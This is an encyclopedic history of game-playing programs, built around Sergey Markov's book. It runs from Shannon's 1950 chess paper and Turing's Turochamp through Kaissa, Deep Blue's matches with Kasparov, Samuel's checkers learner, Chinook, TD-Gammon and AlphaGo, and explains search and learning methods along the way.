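# Sergey Markov's history of game-playing AI in "Okhota na elektroovets"

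## The book, its author and how a machine chooses a move

*Okhota na elektroovets* (Охота на электроовец, "The Hunt for Electric Sheep") is a Russian-language history of artificial intelligence by Sergey Markov, a chess programmer who directs AI development at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The title plays on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* Its topics include programs that play board games. Chess suited early computer scientists because it has exact rules, an indisputable result and many human experts to measure a machine against. Work on chess programs runs from Alan Turing and Claude Shannon's designs of the late 1940s to AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself.

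Neither the book's text nor a publisher's page giving its date and volumes was available. This history is therefore based on the programmers' own papers, other histories of computer chess and interviews with Markov, and nothing in it is attributed to the book.

### The author of SmarThink

Chess programmers know Markov as Sergei Markoff, another transliteration of his Russian name. He is not the political scientist Sergei Markov. His chess engine (a program that chooses chess moves) is called SmarThink. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the Commonwealth of Independent States championship in 2005, and came third in the Commonwealth event in 2008. Markov released version 1.98 in January 2018, after a long round of automated tuning.

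In October 2003 he also described a search technique on a programmers' forum. The Chessprogramming wiki lists it as the Botvinnik-Markoff extension, after him and Mikhail Botvinnik, the Soviet world champion who spent much of his later life on computer chess. The extension deals with a weakness that already appeared in the first recorded game by a chess program, and it is easier to explain after describing that game.

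Markov also wrote about the history of his field on the same forum. In June 2019 he posted about the "mystery" of Alex Bernstein, who led the writing of a chess program at IBM in the 1950s, and about a little-known early "paper machine" by Günter Schliebs. By then he was building AI systems for Sberbank, especially for speech. *Эпоха разумных систем* (2025), Zhanna Komarova's interview with him for the Belarusian magazine Наука и инновации, introduces him as the bank's director for the development of AI technology. His teams at Sberbank work on the language model GigaChat and the image generator Kandinsky, among others. He also founded XX2 VEK, a popular science site.

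### Shannon's problem

Chess machines are older than computers, though most of the early ones were frauds. The most famous, which Baron von Kempelen exhibited in 1769, was a conjuring trick. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, credits the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo with the first true mechanical player, which he designed around 1890. It played a single ending, king and rook against king. An ending that small can be played by fixed rules that give a move for each arrangement of the pieces, but nobody has such a set of rules for the whole game.

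Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked in 1950 what a computer should do instead. His paper, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, appeared in the *Philosophical Magazine*. UC Irvine's *A brief history of computer game programs* (1997) quotes his opening concession that the question was "perhaps of no practical importance" and his reason for pursuing it, that a solution might help solve other problems. These included routing telephone calls and translating between languages.

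Chess is a finite game, so in principle a perfect player is possible. It would list every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each move, and so on until every line ends in a win, a draw or a loss. The result is called the game tree, because it branches at each move. The player would then label the endings and work backwards to find the right move, without needing any judgement about chess.

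The trouble is the size of the tree. Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves in a typical position. A move by White and a reply by Black therefore give 30 × 30, or roughly 10^3, possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, and so the number of possible games comes to about

(10^3)^40 = 10^120.

This is a rough count of lines of play. There are far fewer positions, on the order of 10^43 by Shannon's estimate, because many different lines lead to the same position. He remarked that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. His own figures give a wait closer to 10^106 years, but the search is impractical either way.

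A practical program must therefore stop early, at positions where nobody has yet won, and it needs some way to tell a good position from a bad one. Shannon's answer was an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a number for how good it is for one side. His illustrative version was

f = 200(K−K′) + 9(Q−Q′) + 5(R−R′) + 3(B−B′+N−N′) + (P−P′) − 0.5(D−D′+S−S′+I−I′) + 0.1(M−M′).

The plain letters count White's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights (N) and pawns, and the primed letters count Black's. D, S and I are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which carry a minus sign because they are weaknesses. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king's 200 outweighs everything else on the board combined. If White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, and White has five more legal moves, the position scores 3 − 2 + 0.5 = +1.5, a modest advantage for White.

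Every number in the formula comes from ordinary chess teaching, and Shannon presented it as a sketch. He also saw that a higher-level program could improve on the programmer's weights by varying them slightly, playing games, and keeping whatever won most often. The automated tuning behind SmarThink 1.98 is a related idea. AlphaZero, which came long after Shannon's work, used no handmade formula.

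### Choosing a move

Once a program has scored the positions at the edge of its search, it uses the scores to choose a move. The standard rule, minimax, is to choose the move that leaves the program with the highest score after the opponent's best reply. The program cannot simply aim for the highest-scoring position because the opponent's moves may prevent it from getting there.

For example, a program might have to choose between two moves, A and B, with a search that stops after the opponent's reply. Move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and +1 to the program. The opponent will pick the second, so A is worth +1. Move B also allows several replies, and the first one the program examines leads to a position worth −2. The opponent may have a stronger reply, so B is worth at most −2. Since that is already worse than A, the program can reject B without examining the other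 replies.

That shortcut is alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the minimax choice. Alpha and beta are running bounds on what each side can already guarantee itself. The technique came out of work in the later 1950s and was not part of Shannon's paper. Its great attraction is that a program with pruning picks a move of exactly the same minimax value as a program that searches the entire tree to the same depth.

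How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order of the search. If the program in the example had started with B, it would have had nothing to compare −2 with, and it would have gone through all of B's replies before turning to A. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the limits in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1975). With b moves in every position and a search d plies deep (a ply is one move by one side), full minimax scores b^d final positions. If the best move always comes first and d is even, alpha-beta scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1. For 30 moves and six plies, that is 53,999 positions instead of 729 million. In this ideal case, a program can search about twice as deep with the same effort. Real programs don't know the best move in advance, but a decent guess gives them much of the saving.

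### Type A and type B

Without pruning, Shannon had to deal with the full number of possible positions. He described two search strategies, and his names for them are still used. A type A strategy searches every move to a set depth. A type B strategy searches only selected moves and follows some of them much further than others.

He thought type A would be slow and weak. Three moves by each side give about 10^9 positions. At one microsecond per position, which he called very optimistic, the machine would take more than 16 minutes per move and around ten hours for its half of a 40-move game, while searching only three moves ahead.

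A worse problem than the limited depth was that a fixed limit could stop the search in the middle of an exchange. If White's last move within the limit takes Black's queen, the formula records a gain of nine points, even though Black is about to take White's queen in return. The score is meaningful only when the position is fairly quiet.

Type B addresses both complaints. Shannon proposed one test to decide whether a position was too unsettled to score, for example because a piece was under attack by one of lower value. The machine would keep searching until the position settled, looking at least two moves ahead and at most perhaps ten. A second test would select which moves to consider at all. He had human players in mind here. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one case that Shannon cites, the master considered 16 lines and a total of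 44 positions. That is a tiny fraction of 10^9, yet the master would have beaten the machine.

But the master knew which 44 positions to look at. A type B program has to choose them by a rule of thumb, and if the rule is wrong, the program never examines the winning sacrifice, or the losing one. Alpha-beta skips only branches that provably cannot affect the result. A type A program wastes nearly all its effort but overlooks nothing within its search depth. Shannon favoured type B, which was sensible on the hardware of 1950. Faster machines and alpha-beta pruning later made type A more practical for the builders of the Soviet program Kaissa and of IBM's Deep Blue.

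The preface written some forty years after Shannon's paper and reproduced in *ComputerChess History* credits him with laying the foundations of the field. That seems fair, since most of the vocabulary is his and engines that search with minimax still broadly do what he described.

### Turing's paper machine

Shannon's paper contained no complete program, but in 1948 Turing and the economist David Champernowne devised one on paper, called Turochamp, before any computer existed that could run it. Turing ran it by hand, working through the rules step by step and playing the resulting move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Turochamp*, each move took him more than half an hour. He later began to code the program for the Ferranti computer at Manchester, but never finished.

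Turing published a set of rules in 1953 that were closer to type B than to type A. The program considered all its own moves and all the opponent's replies, then looked further only at what Turing called "considerable" moves. These were chiefly recaptures, captures of undefended pieces and captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one. When none remained, the position was "dead" and the program counted material, with a pawn at 1, a knight at 3, a bishop at 3½, a rook at 5 and a queen at 10. If several moves tied on material, as they usually do, a second score decided between them. It rewarded mobile and defended pieces, a sheltered king, the right to castle and advanced pawns.

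One game survives, played in 1952 against Turing's colleague Alick Glennie. Turochamp had White and lost in 29 moves. Each of its moves took more than half an hour to calculate by hand, for a total of over 14 hours.

Turochamp's play was legal and at times reasonable, but it was also "aimless", a word that *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* repeats from Turing's 1953 account. On its seventh and eighth moves, the program, playing White, pushed the pawns at the two edges of the board two squares each, for no purpose that a chess player would recognise. Its scoring, rather than any plan, helps explain these moves. A pawn earned 0.2 for every rank it had advanced, and a rook earned more when it had more squares to go to, so pushing the pawn in front of a rook raised both scores.

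The program, playing White, did worse at the end of the game. On move 29 its queen took a pawn. Glennie moved a rook to face the queen, which could not leave the line without exposing the king behind it, and Turing resigned. Turing's search rules explain the blunder. The search covered the queen's capture and the rook's reply. White then had no "considerable" move, so the program treated the position as dead and counted White a pawn better off than before. Black would take the queen two plies later, after a quiet White move that the rules left out of the search.

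One game is thin evidence of Turochamp's playing strength, and Turing seems to have applied the program's rules carelessly. When programmers working with the German firm ChessBase rebuilt it decades later, they found that some of his recorded moves did not follow from his published rules. The rebuilt program gave a clearer idea of its strength when Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, played it in 2012 and won in 16 moves.

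Turochamp's lost queen is a simple example of trouble that lies beyond the point where a search stops. Searching deeper pushes that point back but does not remove it, and it brings a more awkward version of the problem. Suppose an engine is bound to lose a bishop but can first give a pointless check, which the opponent must answer, and then another. Each delay uses up two plies. With enough of them, the loss falls beyond the limit of the search, and the engine scores the position as though the bishop were safe. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

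Markov's 2003 extension addresses this problem. Many engines already test a position by letting the side to move pass. If the opponent then has a strong move, that move is a threat. Markov's extension compares the threat with the one found two plies earlier. If they match, the side under threat has spent a move without dealing with it, and may only be putting off the loss. The engine then searches that line more deeply than the rest, so that the delay gains nothing. He presented it on the forum as the "same threat extension", an effective way to resolve the horizon problem. It keeps the full search of type A and adds a little of type B's selectivity in choosing which lines to search further.

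## Chess by search, from the Soviet programs to Deep Blue

### Moscow against Stanford

Programs using Shannon's two strategies played each other in a match that began in November 1966. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, visited the Soviet Union in 1965, and a group at the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP) in Moscow challenged him to a match between chess programs. Alexander Kronrod, who ran the group's laboratory, considered McCarthy's program the best in the United States. According to *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, no two programs had played a match before.

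Kronrod and his colleagues had started on games in 1958 with durak, a Russian card game. That program was a fiasco, according to the biography of Kronrod quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match*, but it gave them the idea of searching to a limited depth. Georgy Adelson-Velsky, Vladimir Arlazarov, Anatoly Uskov and Alexander Zhivotovsky then wrote the chess program, with advice from the chess master Alexander Bitman. It ran on an M-20, though some accounts say it ran on an M-2, an older Soviet computer. Adel'son-Vel'skii, Arlazarov and colleagues (1970) say in *Programming a computer to play chess* that they devised their programs for the M-20 between 1961 and 1966.

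The ITEP program was type A, with an adjustable search depth. Its evaluation function gave extra weight to space, so it tended to push its pawns forward.

Alan Kotok had written the American program with other students at MIT, under McCarthy's direction, and had a first version by 1962. It ran on an IBM 7090, a more powerful machine than the M-20. It was a type B program that considered four moves at the first ply, three at the second, two at the third and fourth, and one at each of the next four. This gave 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 lines, each eight plies long. If every position had 30 legal moves, a full search to five plies would have 30^5 lines, or about 24 million, before any pruning.

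Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the next important chess program at MIT, remembered wider limits. His recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki gives them as 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which makes 576 lines. He also remembered that Kotok's program had alpha-beta pruning, although *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* says that it did not. Greenblatt is probably right, because Kotok's 1962 report mentions an "alpha-beta heuristic". A contributor to sje's *Forty five years ago*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, noticed this. The disagreement matters little for the match, because pruning saves time on the moves that a program examines but cannot bring back a move that it has already thrown out.

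The two sides telegraphed their moves once a week, and the four games took about nine months. They had agreed to call a game drawn if neither program had mated or announced mate by move 40, since neither could play an ending. The ITEP group used two versions of its program. The three-ply version drew both its games and the five-ply version won both, in 19 and 41 moves, giving ITEP the match 3–1.

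Two of the American program's mistakes in the 19-move game show what went wrong for it as Black. On move 12 it moved an attacked knight to g5, where a white pawn attacked it again and it had no safe square left. Five moves later its rook took a pawn on f5 and stopped guarding g8. White's rook went to g8 with check, and the queen mated on the next move. A full search of four plies would have exposed both mistakes. Kotok's program followed its chosen lines for eight plies, so White's strongest replies were probably not among the few it considered. Botvinnik said its rule for rejecting moves "threw out the baby with the bath water".

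Four games are weak evidence about type A and type B in general. The most useful comparison is between the two ITEP versions. The one that searched two plies deeper won both its games and the other drew both against the same opponent, but with two games each that could be luck. Kotok's program was also a poor example of type B. Greenblatt thought its limits "incredibly wrong", and his own program, Mac Hack Six, which was also selective, was the first to have any success against people in tournaments. It won three games, drew three and lost twelve, for a rating of about 1400, roughly that of a strong beginner.

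Kronrod lost his laboratory soon afterwards. The Communist Party reprimanded him for signing a letter in defence of the mathematician Alexander Esenin-Volpin, whom the authorities had put in an asylum for his anti-Communist views. Physicists at ITEP, already annoyed that chess was using up computer time, used the reprimand as an excuse to force him out.

### Kaissa

Arlazarov and Uskov continued their work at another Moscow institute, the Institute of Control Sciences, where Mikhail Donskoy joined them. Their new program ran on an ICL 4/70, a British computer compatible with the IBM 360. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kaissa*, the work began in 1970, and the program was named Kaissa, after the goddess of chess, in 1972.

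Kaissa still searched every move, but to a variable depth, so it could follow the more interesting lines further. This partly answered Shannon's complaint about searches that stop in the middle of an exchange.

Full search also needed less computation than before, because programmers had found better ways to order moves for alpha-beta, such as the killer heuristic. Suppose a program examines a quiet pawn move for White and finds that Black can reply with checkmate. When it examines White's next candidate, it tries the same mating move first. Unless the new candidate stops the mate, the program can reject it after looking at one reply. Another technique, the transposition table, stores the scores of positions so that a program can look them up when different move orders lead to the same position, as they often do. This needed more memory, and the M-20 had only 24 thousand bytes, which left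 little room for stored positions.

For endings with few pieces, Soviet researchers also used a method that works backwards from checkmate instead of searching forwards. The mathematician Alexander Brudno applied it in 1969 to the "untouchable king" problem, in which White must give mate without moving its own king. The method gives rank 0 to every position in which Black is checkmated, then rank 1 to positions from which White can reach one of these in a single move, and continues backwards from there. A position that never receives a rank is not a win. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* describes this as the first chess problem that a computer solved before a human did. The same procedure later showed that two bishops always beat a lone knight, an ending that players had thought was sometimes drawn.

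In 1972 Kaissa played two games against the readers of the popular newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. The paper printed the program's move every Sunday, and readers mailed in their replies. Kaissa drew one game and lost the other. Boris Spassky had the same result against the readers the year before, when he was world champion. The comparison makes Kaissa look stronger than it was, because a program gains a lot from having hours to spend on each move.

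The first World Computer Chess Championship took place in Stockholm in 1974, with 13 programs from eight countries. Kaissa won all four of its games and took the title. Its most dangerous rival was Northwestern University's Chess 4.0, a full-search program that lost to another program in the second round and never met Kaissa in the tournament. The two drew an exhibition game afterwards, so it remained unclear which was stronger.

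Kaissa did not stay at the top for long. The Soviet government decided that the programmers would be more useful on practical projects, and Arlazarov's group moved to a different institute to write database software. Kaissa received only minor changes after that. It came second in the 1977 championship and seventh in 1980. It also lost an exhibition match to Chess 4.6, a later version of its old rival, which Marsland takes as a sign that the American program had been developed and tested far more in the meantime. The programs that overtook Kaissa searched in much the same way, so this record does not suggest that its method had failed.

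### Botvinnik's alternative

Botvinnik wanted a program to choose moves as a master does. He had held the world title for most of 1948–1963, and as an electrical engineer he knew something about computers. In 1968 he published a method for finding weak points in the opponent's position and organising attacks on them. He developed his program, Pioneer, from this idea.

Botvinnik thought a move was worth considering only if it served a goal. Reznitsky and Chudakoff, who worked on the program Pioneer at the Soviet power-engineering research institute, describe how it divided a position into "chains", groups of pieces and the paths they would take towards an objective. Pioneer formed these chains by fixed rules and used them to score positions, order moves and decide where to stop searching. It could in principle look far ahead because it ignored anything irrelevant to the attack.

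One of Botvinnik's test positions came from his 1938 win against José Raúl Capablanca. White gives up a bishop and then a knight for an attack that wins twelve moves later. Botvinnik's method found the combination, but Fritz 2, one of the stronger chess programs of the 1990s, could not find it.

Botvinnik's program had more trouble with simple positions. A colleague recalled Botvinnik's frustration when it correctly identified a weakness and attacked it but missed a checkmate in two moves. The programmers added a special case for that, but the program then failed to take an undefended piece, and after they fixed this, another problem appeared. Botvinnik was used to teaching future world champions, who didn't need to be told to look for a mate in two. A full search doesn't need a special case for this either, because it examines every move, including the one that leads to mate.

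Pioneer was still unfinished after ten years. In *Computers in chess*, Botvinnik blamed the difficulty of the problem, the discouragement of his mathematicians as the work dragged on and, above all, a shortage of computer time, which was sometimes not available at all. The last complaint deserves some weight, given what had happened at ITEP. But more computer time may not have prevented the blunders, which came from what the method left out. Reznitsky and Chudakoff were still reporting on Pioneer as work in progress about two decades after it began.

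### Belle, Levy and Deep Thought

A clearer test came at the 1980 world championship in Linz, where Chaos and Belle tied for first place. Chaos was one of the few selective programs still competing. Belle, built by Ken Thompson and a colleague at Bell Labs, searched every move and used special hardware to track and evaluate positions. Belle won the playoff convincingly, which Marsland considers perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search can more than make up for an apparent lack of chess knowledge. However, this was a single playoff, and Belle could search so deeply partly because of its hardware.

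Thompson visited Moscow in the early 1980s, planning to demonstrate Belle to the Soviet Chess Federation and Botvinnik, according to Friedel (2020), who spent the week there with him. By then the strongest chess machines were American.

In 1968 David Levy, a chess master who knew a lot about computers, bet McCarthy and several others £500 that no program would beat him within ten years. He described his approach to playing machines as "do nothing, but do it well". In a quiet position with nothing to calculate, the program would make aimless moves that weakened its position while Levy prepared to attack. He won the bet in 1978 by scoring 3½ out of 5 against Chess 4.7. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, 4–0.

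Levy's run ended in 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its designers, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that he had wanted to find out what would happen if a machine like Belle ran perhaps a thousand times faster. An ordinary processor needs many small operations to move a knight or count the squares that a rook attacks, whereas a chess chip has circuits that do these jobs directly. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second. That was enough to beat several grandmasters, but Garry Kasparov, the world champion, won both games of an exhibition match against it in 1989.

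### Deep Blue

IBM backed the successor, Deep Blue, which searched in parallel at several levels (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). Its 1997 version had 480 chess chips, 16 for each of the 30 general-purpose processors in an IBM supercomputer. The processors searched the first few plies, then handed positions to the chips, which searched the remaining plies and scored the results.

At its fastest, this machine examined about 200 million positions a second, nearly 300 times as many as Deep Thought. The gain in depth was much smaller. With 30 moves in each position and perfect move ordering, each additional ply multiplies the work of alpha-beta by about 5.5, the square root of 30. A machine 300 times as fast can therefore search only a little over three plies deeper in the same time. The designers could not rely on speed alone, and Hsu writes that they stressed speed mainly at the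 start.

Deep Blue typically examined 20 to 40 billion positions before it moved, which takes 100 to 200 seconds at top speed. With that many positions, some scores are bound to be wrong, and one wrong score can decide the move. The team's main protection against such errors was search extensions. If one reply holds White's position and every other reply loses a rook, the value of the whole line depends on the score of that one reply, so the program searches it more deeply to check the score. The designers had already used this kind of extension in Deep Thought. Like Markov's later extension, it searches selected lines beyond the normal depth of a full search.

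The evaluation function had also grown since Shannon's formula, which used ten kinds of feature. Deep Blue's chips recognised roughly 8,000 patterns, including details of king safety and pawn structure, and added up their values. People had chosen the patterns and set most of the values by hand. The machine also had an opening book, a store of known good moves for the start of the game that it could play without searching.

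### Kasparov's two matches

In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game, walking from board to board for more than five hours. Eight of the machines carried his name, as he recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010).

Kasparov first played a match against Deep Blue in February 1996 and lost the opening game. No computer had previously beaten a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. He then won the second, fifth and sixth games, drew the other two, and took the match 4–2. Deep Blue was examining about 100 million positions a second at the time. Over the following year, the team doubled Deep Blue's speed and revised the program based on the games.

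The rematch in May 1997 also had six games. Kasparov won the first and Deep Blue the second. Three draws followed, and Kasparov lost the sixth game in 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½–2½.

Most of the later argument concerned the second game. Kasparov had prepared for a machine and, according to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich in *A new era*, chose a variation that he did not expect to be in Deep Blue's opening database. He also expected it to go after some pawns in the middlegame. Instead it played quiet moves that cut off his counterplay. Levy had counted on computers not to play this sort of chess. Kasparov resigned, and analysts soon found that he could probably have forced a draw from the final position. He suggested that a human might have helped the machine and asked to see the records of its calculations.

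IBM denied interfering during the games and said its people had adjusted the program only between games, as the rules allowed. It later published the logs. It also turned down Kasparov's request for another match and retired the machine. This gave his supporters a fair complaint about the small sample, but not evidence of cheating. Grandmasters were among those advising the team, and one would hope for unexpectedly good moves from a machine with better evaluation and deeper search.

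The last game raised another objection. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann, a solid defence that he rarely played, and got two moves in the wrong order. Deep Blue replied with a known knight sacrifice that its team had put in its opening book. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* maintains that the machine would not have found the move by itself. Even if that is true, Deep Blue still had to win the position that followed, and Kasparov was also relying on his memory of the opening.

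The result is therefore weaker evidence of relative strength than the headlines suggested. In his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, gives his view that Kasparov was still the stronger player in 1997. A one-point margin over six games, with one of Kasparov's losses due to an opening mistake, is consistent with that view.

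Kasparov's account of the match changed slowly. Twenty years afterward he published a book about it, *Deep Thinking*, and he has said that writing it was painful and a kind of therapy. In the book he writes that his defeat was "also a victory for humans", starting with the people who built the machine.

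## Checkers, backgammon and Go, and programs that learn from play

Deep Blue's team relied mostly on hand-set values in its evaluation function, but other programmers tried to make a program learn these values by playing. This work began with checkers in the early 1950s, also at IBM, and moved on to backgammon and Go before returning to chess.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. His program, which he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), picked its moves by minimax and scored positions with a formula of weighted features like Shannon's. It usually looked at least three plies ahead and kept going while captures were pending, up to a limit of 20 plies.

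The program changed the weights in a new way. Suppose the formula gives the current position +2, but a search several plies ahead gives it +5. The search covers more of the game, so its score is probably more accurate and the formula has undervalued the position. The program therefore gave more weight to features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. It also replaced uninformative features with others from a reserve list.

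Samuel had two copies of the program play each other. One changed its weights during the game while the other kept them fixed. If the learning copy won, the fixed copy adopted its weights. If the learning copy kept losing, the program made a large arbitrary change to its formula, in case small adjustments could no longer improve it.

With this method, a program could settle on a formula that is consistent but useless, because it only makes its scores agree with its own later scores. Samuel guarded against this by keeping one term fixed, the advantage in pieces. He noted that if the sign of that term had been reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

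The program also learned by rote, storing positions from its games with the scores from its searches. If a three-ply search later ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-ply search, the program in effect searched six plies ahead. Rote learning was slow and helped most in openings and endings. Adjusting the weights worked faster and helped most in the middle of the game, but the improvement soon levelled off.

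After eight to ten hours of machine time, the program could play better than Samuel, who admitted that he was not a very good player. In 1963 it won a game against a capable opponent. According to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007), people exaggerated this result until some believed that the game was solved. Samuel made no such claim, and reported in a 1967 sequel to his first paper that the world champion, W. F. Hellman, had beaten the program in all four games they played by mail and had drawn one hurried game over the board.

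Samuel thought the main obstacle was the list of features. The program could reweight the features but had no effective way to create new ones. He had consulted some of the best checkers players in the world, and they could not put most of what they knew into words.

### Chinook

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) contrasts Samuel's program, which learned from its wins and losses, with Chinook, whose strength came from a large memory and fast search. Schaeffer's group tried to tune Chinook's weights automatically, using neural networks and other methods, but tuning by hand worked better.

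Chinook's great opponent was Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games since 1950. He once compared chess to a limitless ocean and checkers to "a bottomless well". They played for a world title in London in August 1992, and Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. Opening mistakes caused three of Chinook's four losses, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. In response, the team built a much larger opening book and spent months checking it by computer.

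It also enlarged the endgame databases, which list whether each position with few pieces left is a win, a loss or a draw. By the rematch they held about 148 billion positions. Chinook searched at least 19 plies ahead, so its searches often reached the databases early in a game, and it could then replace an estimate with a known result. Don Lafferty, probably the second-best human player, once steered into an ending that he believed was drawn but that Chinook's databases listed as a win.

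The rematch began in Boston in August 1994. After six draws Tinsley felt ill and withdrew, and doctors diagnosed cancer within days. He died the following April. Chinook became champion by forfeit, but six draws are far too few to show which was stronger.

Schaeffer's group then set out to find the result of perfect play. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so the group searched both backwards from finished games and forwards from the opening. The backward search, a method Soviet researchers had used for chess endings, produced databases with the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the board clears quickly and most lines of play reach a position in the databases.

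The proof could also skip most of the game, because showing that Black cannot force a win requires only one adequate White reply to each Black move. The forward search therefore examined about 10^14 positions, or about one in five million of the game's positions. In 2007 the group announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. It had "weakly" solved checkers, meaning that it had a strategy that never loses from the starting position, but not the right result for every position that could arise.

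American Scientist considers the objection that Samuel wanted to understand learning, and that a program can win at checkers without adding much to that understanding. It finds the objection hard to defend because search methods had proved useful in other fields, such as bioinformatics, while programs modelled on human thought had achieved less. That was a reasonable reading in 2012, but it looked weaker in 2016, when a program that relied heavily on learning beat one of the best Go players in the world.

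### Backgammon and TD-Gammon

Backgammon was the first clear success for programs that learn, partly because dice make deep search require so much computation. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, and a player typically has about 20 ways to play each one, so each ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 30 in chess. Three plies give 64 million positions. Alpha-beta pruning also eliminates less of the search, because the program has to average over the possible rolls instead of assuming the worst one.

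A backgammon program depends heavily on its evaluation function. Hans Berliner's BKG 9.8, whose function was designed by hand, beat the world champion Luigi Villa 7–1 in a short match in 1979, helped by some lucky dice rolls.

Gerald Tesauro at IBM replaced the handmade formula with a neural network, a set of simple connected units whose adjustable weights determine its output. His program, TD-Gammon, used the network to estimate the chances of winning from a description of the board, then chose the move that led to the best estimate.

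Tesauro trained the network by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction of a game's result towards the prediction made a move later. If V_t is the estimated chance of winning at move t, the change in the weights w is

Δw = α(V_{t+1} − V_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w V_k.

The first bracket is the temporal difference. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the rule changes the weights to raise it. The gradient ∇_w V_k gives the direction in which to change each weight. The step size α keeps the changes small, and λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction reaches positions further back in the game.

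At the end of the game, the actual result replaces V_{t+1}. This ties the estimates to real outcomes, which Samuel's method did not do. A position just before a win gets a high estimate, then positions that tend to lead to it do too, and over many games the information spreads back towards the opening.

TD-Gammon learned by self-play, training on games against itself. It began with random weights, and its first games could last hundreds or even thousands of moves. After about 300,000 games, an early version given only the rules played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert moves.

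Tesauro then added some of Neurogammon's handmade features. Version 1.0, also trained on 300,000 games, finished 13 points behind leading players over 51 games. Version 2.1, trained on 1.5 million games, finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games. Luck has a large effect on a 40-game backgammon score, and the later version also searched one ply further, so training does not explain the whole gain. Still, the program's choices led experts to change how they played some opening rolls.

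The method did not transfer easily to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several attempts. NeuroChess won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, an ordinary chess program. Meep, which started from random weights and learned by self-play, won 13 of 15 games against international masters, but it still used handmade features and alpha-beta search. Dice probably made self-play easier in backgammon because they force a program into varied positions, while a chess program can keep repeating the same mistakes.

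### Go and AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so the game tree is very large, and positions are also hard to evaluate. All stones are alike, and the value of each depends on the stones around it, so a piece count like Shannon's for chess doesn't give even a rough score. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody found successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn them.

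Go programmers first found a way to do without an evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays many random games from it to the end and counts its wins. Although the moves are poor, the result of each finished game is certain. According to a Masaryk University article, which uses 100 such games as an example, this method produced the first wins over decent human players, on small 9 × 9 boards.

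Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, chooses these trials more carefully. Each trial follows the existing tree to its edge, adds a new position, estimates its value and uses the estimate to update every position along the way. Later trials more often follow moves that have done well, so the tree grows deepest where play looks promising.

AlphaGo, from Google's London AI company DeepMind, added two neural networks. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, after which it correctly predicted the players' next move 57% of the time. A second version then improved by playing against earlier copies of itself.

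The value network estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, because a network trained on whole games had tended to memorise them. Successive positions in one game are nearly identical and share the same result.

In the search, each trial chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of earlier trials of the move, P is its probability from the policy network, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of trials of all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c = 1 and N = 100. Move A has had 80 trials, with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.6, which gives 0.55 + 6/81 = 0.62. Move B has had 20, with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.3, which gives 0.50 + 3/21 = 0.64. The next trial goes to B, although A has the better average result so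 far, because B has been tried less often.

For each new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. When its time ran out, it played the move with the most trials.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, while tens of millions of people watched online, according to Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* ranked Lee among the top three players in the world. The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. The policy network put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, but the search selected it, so the program was doing more than imitating its training games.

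### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. It replaced the earlier two networks with one and no longer used playouts. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The speed of this progress later figured in disputes about how fast AI might advance.

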